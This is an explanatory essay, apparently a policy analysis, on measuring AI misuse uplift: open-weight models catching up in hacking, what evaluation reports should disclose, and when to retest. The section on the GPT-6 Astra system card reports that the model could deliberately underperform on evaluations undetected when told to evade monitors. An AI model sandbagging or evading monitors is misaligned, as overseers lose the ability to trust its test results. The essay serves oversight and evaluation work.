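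Because of these gaps, companies mostly combine the evidence by judgement. Anthropic's Risk Reports work this way, and *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same approach in that model's system card. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but this involved judgement calls because the model had reached the top of many concrete tests. A formula would still require judgement, but critics could see which number they had to dispute and how far it would have to move to change the conclusion.

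### What happens as open models catch up

The success rate without the company's model does not stay at 5%, because attackers can use other models, and the best open-weight ones are not far behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In late May, Epoch noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly from around three months in October 2025.

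AISI, which tests AI for the British government, found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking is narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the closed models they most resembled. Through most of 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind.

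The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier. AISI also ran both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new. The range therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

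Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 was about as good at hacking as the leading closed models had been 6–7 months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American models at writing exploits. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A known weakness of its data is that people who test open models through third-party hosts may get a degraded version.

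The tests may also understate what open models can do. AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch both compare models using simple, standard tools instead of the coding software that models train with. An attacker would use that software, which works better.

A reasonable planning figure for hacking is therefore about half a year, give or take several months. There is less evidence for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. It also warns that these results do not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

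In the invented example, suppose an equally capable open model appears on 1 July and every attacker can fine-tune it as well as they could the stolen weights. Each of the ten attempts in the second half of the year then has a 55% chance of success, whatever the company does. Even if the company's weights never leak, AI adds 5.3 successes that year, with 0.3 coming through the guarded service before July and 5 through the open model afterwards. The company's contribution is 0.3, plus 4.7 times the chance that its weights leaked in January.

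A test matched to a customer's account would have found the 0.3 correctly, and the company could fairly cite it as evidence about its own service, but it would have given no warning of the 5. The test on the fine-tuned weights would have given that warning in January. It measures what people may be able to download by summer, which is useful to hospitals, software companies and governments even if the company's own security is perfect. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get comparable open ones.

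Preparation is harder when frontier models improve quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months, and models released after February exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, an open model that trails the leading models by 4 to 7 months can complete tasks about a third to a little over half as long as they can.

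Open models are also cheap to run. One full attempt at the long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The safeguards on the open models barely slowed AISI down. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An evaluator who measured the "no model" success rate in early 2025 would need to measure it again, this time giving the comparison group GLM-5.3.

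A matched result needs a date and a comparison. For example, a report might say, "In December 2026, our service gave lone attackers little help beyond what they could get from GLM-5.3." A reader can check that claim again the following spring.

### What the report has to state

Readers can't put a success rate into the formula unless they know which row it belongs to. Much of the information they need is simple, but leaving out any one item can make the result unusable.

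| The report states | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | The company may release a different version from the one it tested |
| Which safeguards were on | The same model can score near zero or near the top |
| The evaluators' access | Only someone with the same access or less falls within a failed test |
| The tools and internet access | Better tools can multiply a score |
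| The effort: people, hours, attempts, money | A reader can compare it with an attacker's |
| The assumed actor and what that actor already has | Uplift depends on the starting point |
| Results before and after safeguards | The gap between them shows how much depends on the safeguards |

Bowen and colleagues mainly call for the last item. They examined what leading companies disclosed and found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, used methods that were hard to compare, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. They recommend that the law require companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and set a minimum for what companies tell the public.

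*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) provides a detailed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because published reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. The first version covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, so a company reporting a hacking test has to adapt it. Reports on trials with human participants also need details that benchmark reports don't, such as how the organisers recruited people.

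A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared the checklist with three company reports from spring 2025, which predate the checklist. According to the follow-up, several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. A test may therefore have been careful even if the public report gives few details, but readers outside government still can't tell whether it was.

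In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with the requirements of the EU Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each described some of their methods. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as "Not Mentioned".

Even the three better reporters gave readers different information. Anthropic said which methods it had used for particular tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as helpful-only versions for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI said that it had used helpful-only versions and better scaffolding for GPT-5 "where relevant", in the institute's words, but did not specify which tests. Google DeepMind gave unusually exact figures for effort, including 43 runs of 45 minutes against 16 runs of two hours on one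 set of research tasks. A reader could compare Google DeepMind's effort with an attacker's, but could compare OpenAI's only on the tests where it gave the number of attempts.

The five missing entries are only weak evidence that those companies skipped the work, since they may have done it without publishing the results. But nobody outside the companies can use unpublished results in an estimate of risk. This matters especially for DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models anyone can download.

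CSIS suggests disclosing enough about methods and limits for an auditor to check the work, while withholding instructions that would enable misuse. For the invented example, the public part of the report might read: "We tested the release version in December 2026. We assumed lone attackers with no special training and estimate that they make 20 attempts a year, but the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Our service adds 0.6 successes a year while its safeguards work and the weights stay secure. If the weights leaked, we would expect between 5 and 10. We expect open models to reach this level around mid-2027." A government body could also receive the transcripts and the list of tasks.

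### Two system cards from 2026

Developers publish most of this information in system cards, the long reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out within two days of each other in September, and they handle the list differently.

OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes at the top of the Astra card, which is a good way to tie results to versions. On 22 September it corrected scores on a health test after finding a misconfiguration, and added an appendix for two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Otherwise, someone comparing Astra's card with last year's could mistake a change in the older model, or in the test, for progress.

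The safeguards in place vary between tests in the card. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect customers, and states that these results measure only one layer of protection. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the extra protections for that age group in place. Both choices are sensible, but anyone who quotes a number from the card also needs to report which safeguards were in place.

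OpenAI reports effort well in its tests of longer conversations. It gives the result for a budget of n attempts and counts the model as holding out only if it resists all n, so a reader can look up the number of attempts that a particular attacker could make. The attackers were automated, and some had played no part in Astra's training, which guards against mistaking recognition of familiar attacks for broader resistance. It is still hard to determine what human skill and budget an automated attacker corresponds to, so the assumed actor remains the weakest item.

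Astra also presents a problem that a checklist cannot solve, because the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, but a low score for a model with this ability still needs evidence that the model was trying.

In the other card, Anthropic gives hacking scores for Mythos 5.1 but not for the more heavily guarded Fable 5.1, whose classifiers intervened in every test. The result after safeguards therefore shows only that the filters worked on Anthropic's own prompts, not how well they hold up against someone trying to get past them.

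In the previous card in the series, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic specified the version, the safeguard setting and the actor, so readers are unlikely to mistake this for a claim about how much Fable 5 could help an attacker with few resources.

Outsiders have begun to check such claims. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise behind a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR notes that the conclusion relies heavily on labor-intensive tests. As far as it could tell, the newest automated test for this threshold came from the Claude Opus 4.8 card of 28 May, which was three months old and had been followed by at least two stronger models. MCNAIR could raise this point only because the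 list of tests was published.

Some cards rely on older ones. In July, Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by observing that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This saves work and is usually sound, but an error in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over. The newer report should therefore include the dates of the older tests and the access the evaluators had.

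Readers most often go wrong when they compare results between companies. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum Group, points out that OpenAI's launch page compared Astra with Claude on hacking tests using scores from Mythos, which ran with fewer classifiers than the public Fable 5.1. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote. Mythos was the right choice for comparing underlying ability, but a buyer who missed the footnote would think that Fable 5.1 could do things its filters block. Reports should therefore list the safeguard setting next to each score.

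### When to test again

Each input to the formula can change after the report comes out, and different changes call for different tests.

| Event | What it changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides to publish the weights | Everyone able to run the model gets full access | Retraining tests at several budgets, before publication |
| A fine-tuning service opens | Customers gain a new type of access | Fine-tuning through the service, with its checks running |
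| A new tier of customer gets looser safeguards | Some attempts move to a weaker set of safeguards | The safeguard test, with that tier's exact settings |
| Someone breaches the company or a customer | The chance of deeper access jumps | The tests for whatever the intruder reached |
| Someone finds a better elicitation method | Success rates rise at several types of access | The ability test first, then the guarded service |

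New access tiers are easy to overlook because each one seems small. In the invented example, suppose 2 of the 20 attempts come from people who have obtained an approved account, where the success rate is 30%. The total number of expected successes then rises from 0.6 to 1.04, close to the effect of a 5% chance of a leak.

OpenAI's launch of Astra shows how quickly a developer can add access tiers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the Daybreak programme got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that trusted users would eventually get more advanced functions. Each step changes what some customers can obtain, and a test of the launch version would not cover the later steps.

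New products can matter as much as new customers. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", agents that run continuously on the same model. The weights did not change, but an attacker who had been supervising a chat window could now leave an agent working overnight. A company that retests only when it trains a new model would miss this change.

Testing after a breach can't prevent the weights from leaking, so the company should already have results for retrained weights on file. By then, it can still check that those results are current and tell the people who need to prepare. In the example, the expected number of extra successes rises from 1.07 to as many as 10, and better filters on the service would barely reduce that number.

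A better elicitation method is the hardest trigger to notice, because it may come from a hobbyist or a rival company. Suppose new tools raise the success rate with fine-tuned weights from 55% to 70% and leave the rate for the guarded service at 8%. The total becomes 0.6 + 12.4p, and the leak probability at which it is double the guarded figure falls from 6.4% to 4.8%. Security that was good enough may therefore become inadequate even if the model has not changed.

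Companies have tried to write this trigger into their rules. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a policy that required full new tests if a model was notably more capable in risky fields, defined as four times the effective computing power, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, and Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily. An advantage of the rule was that its deadline did not depend on anyone noticing a breakthrough. According to *Section 2*, the policy that replaced it in February 2026 requires Anthropic to discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its last Risk Report. That wording covers new models better than old ones that people have learned to use more effectively.

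CSIS asks for recurring tests as well as new tests after any material change in performance. For a frontier model that is still on sale, six months is a sensible limit on the time between tests. Open models take about that long to catch up with frontier models in hacking, so evaluators will need to redo the comparison with what attackers can download by then, even if none of the events in the table has happened.
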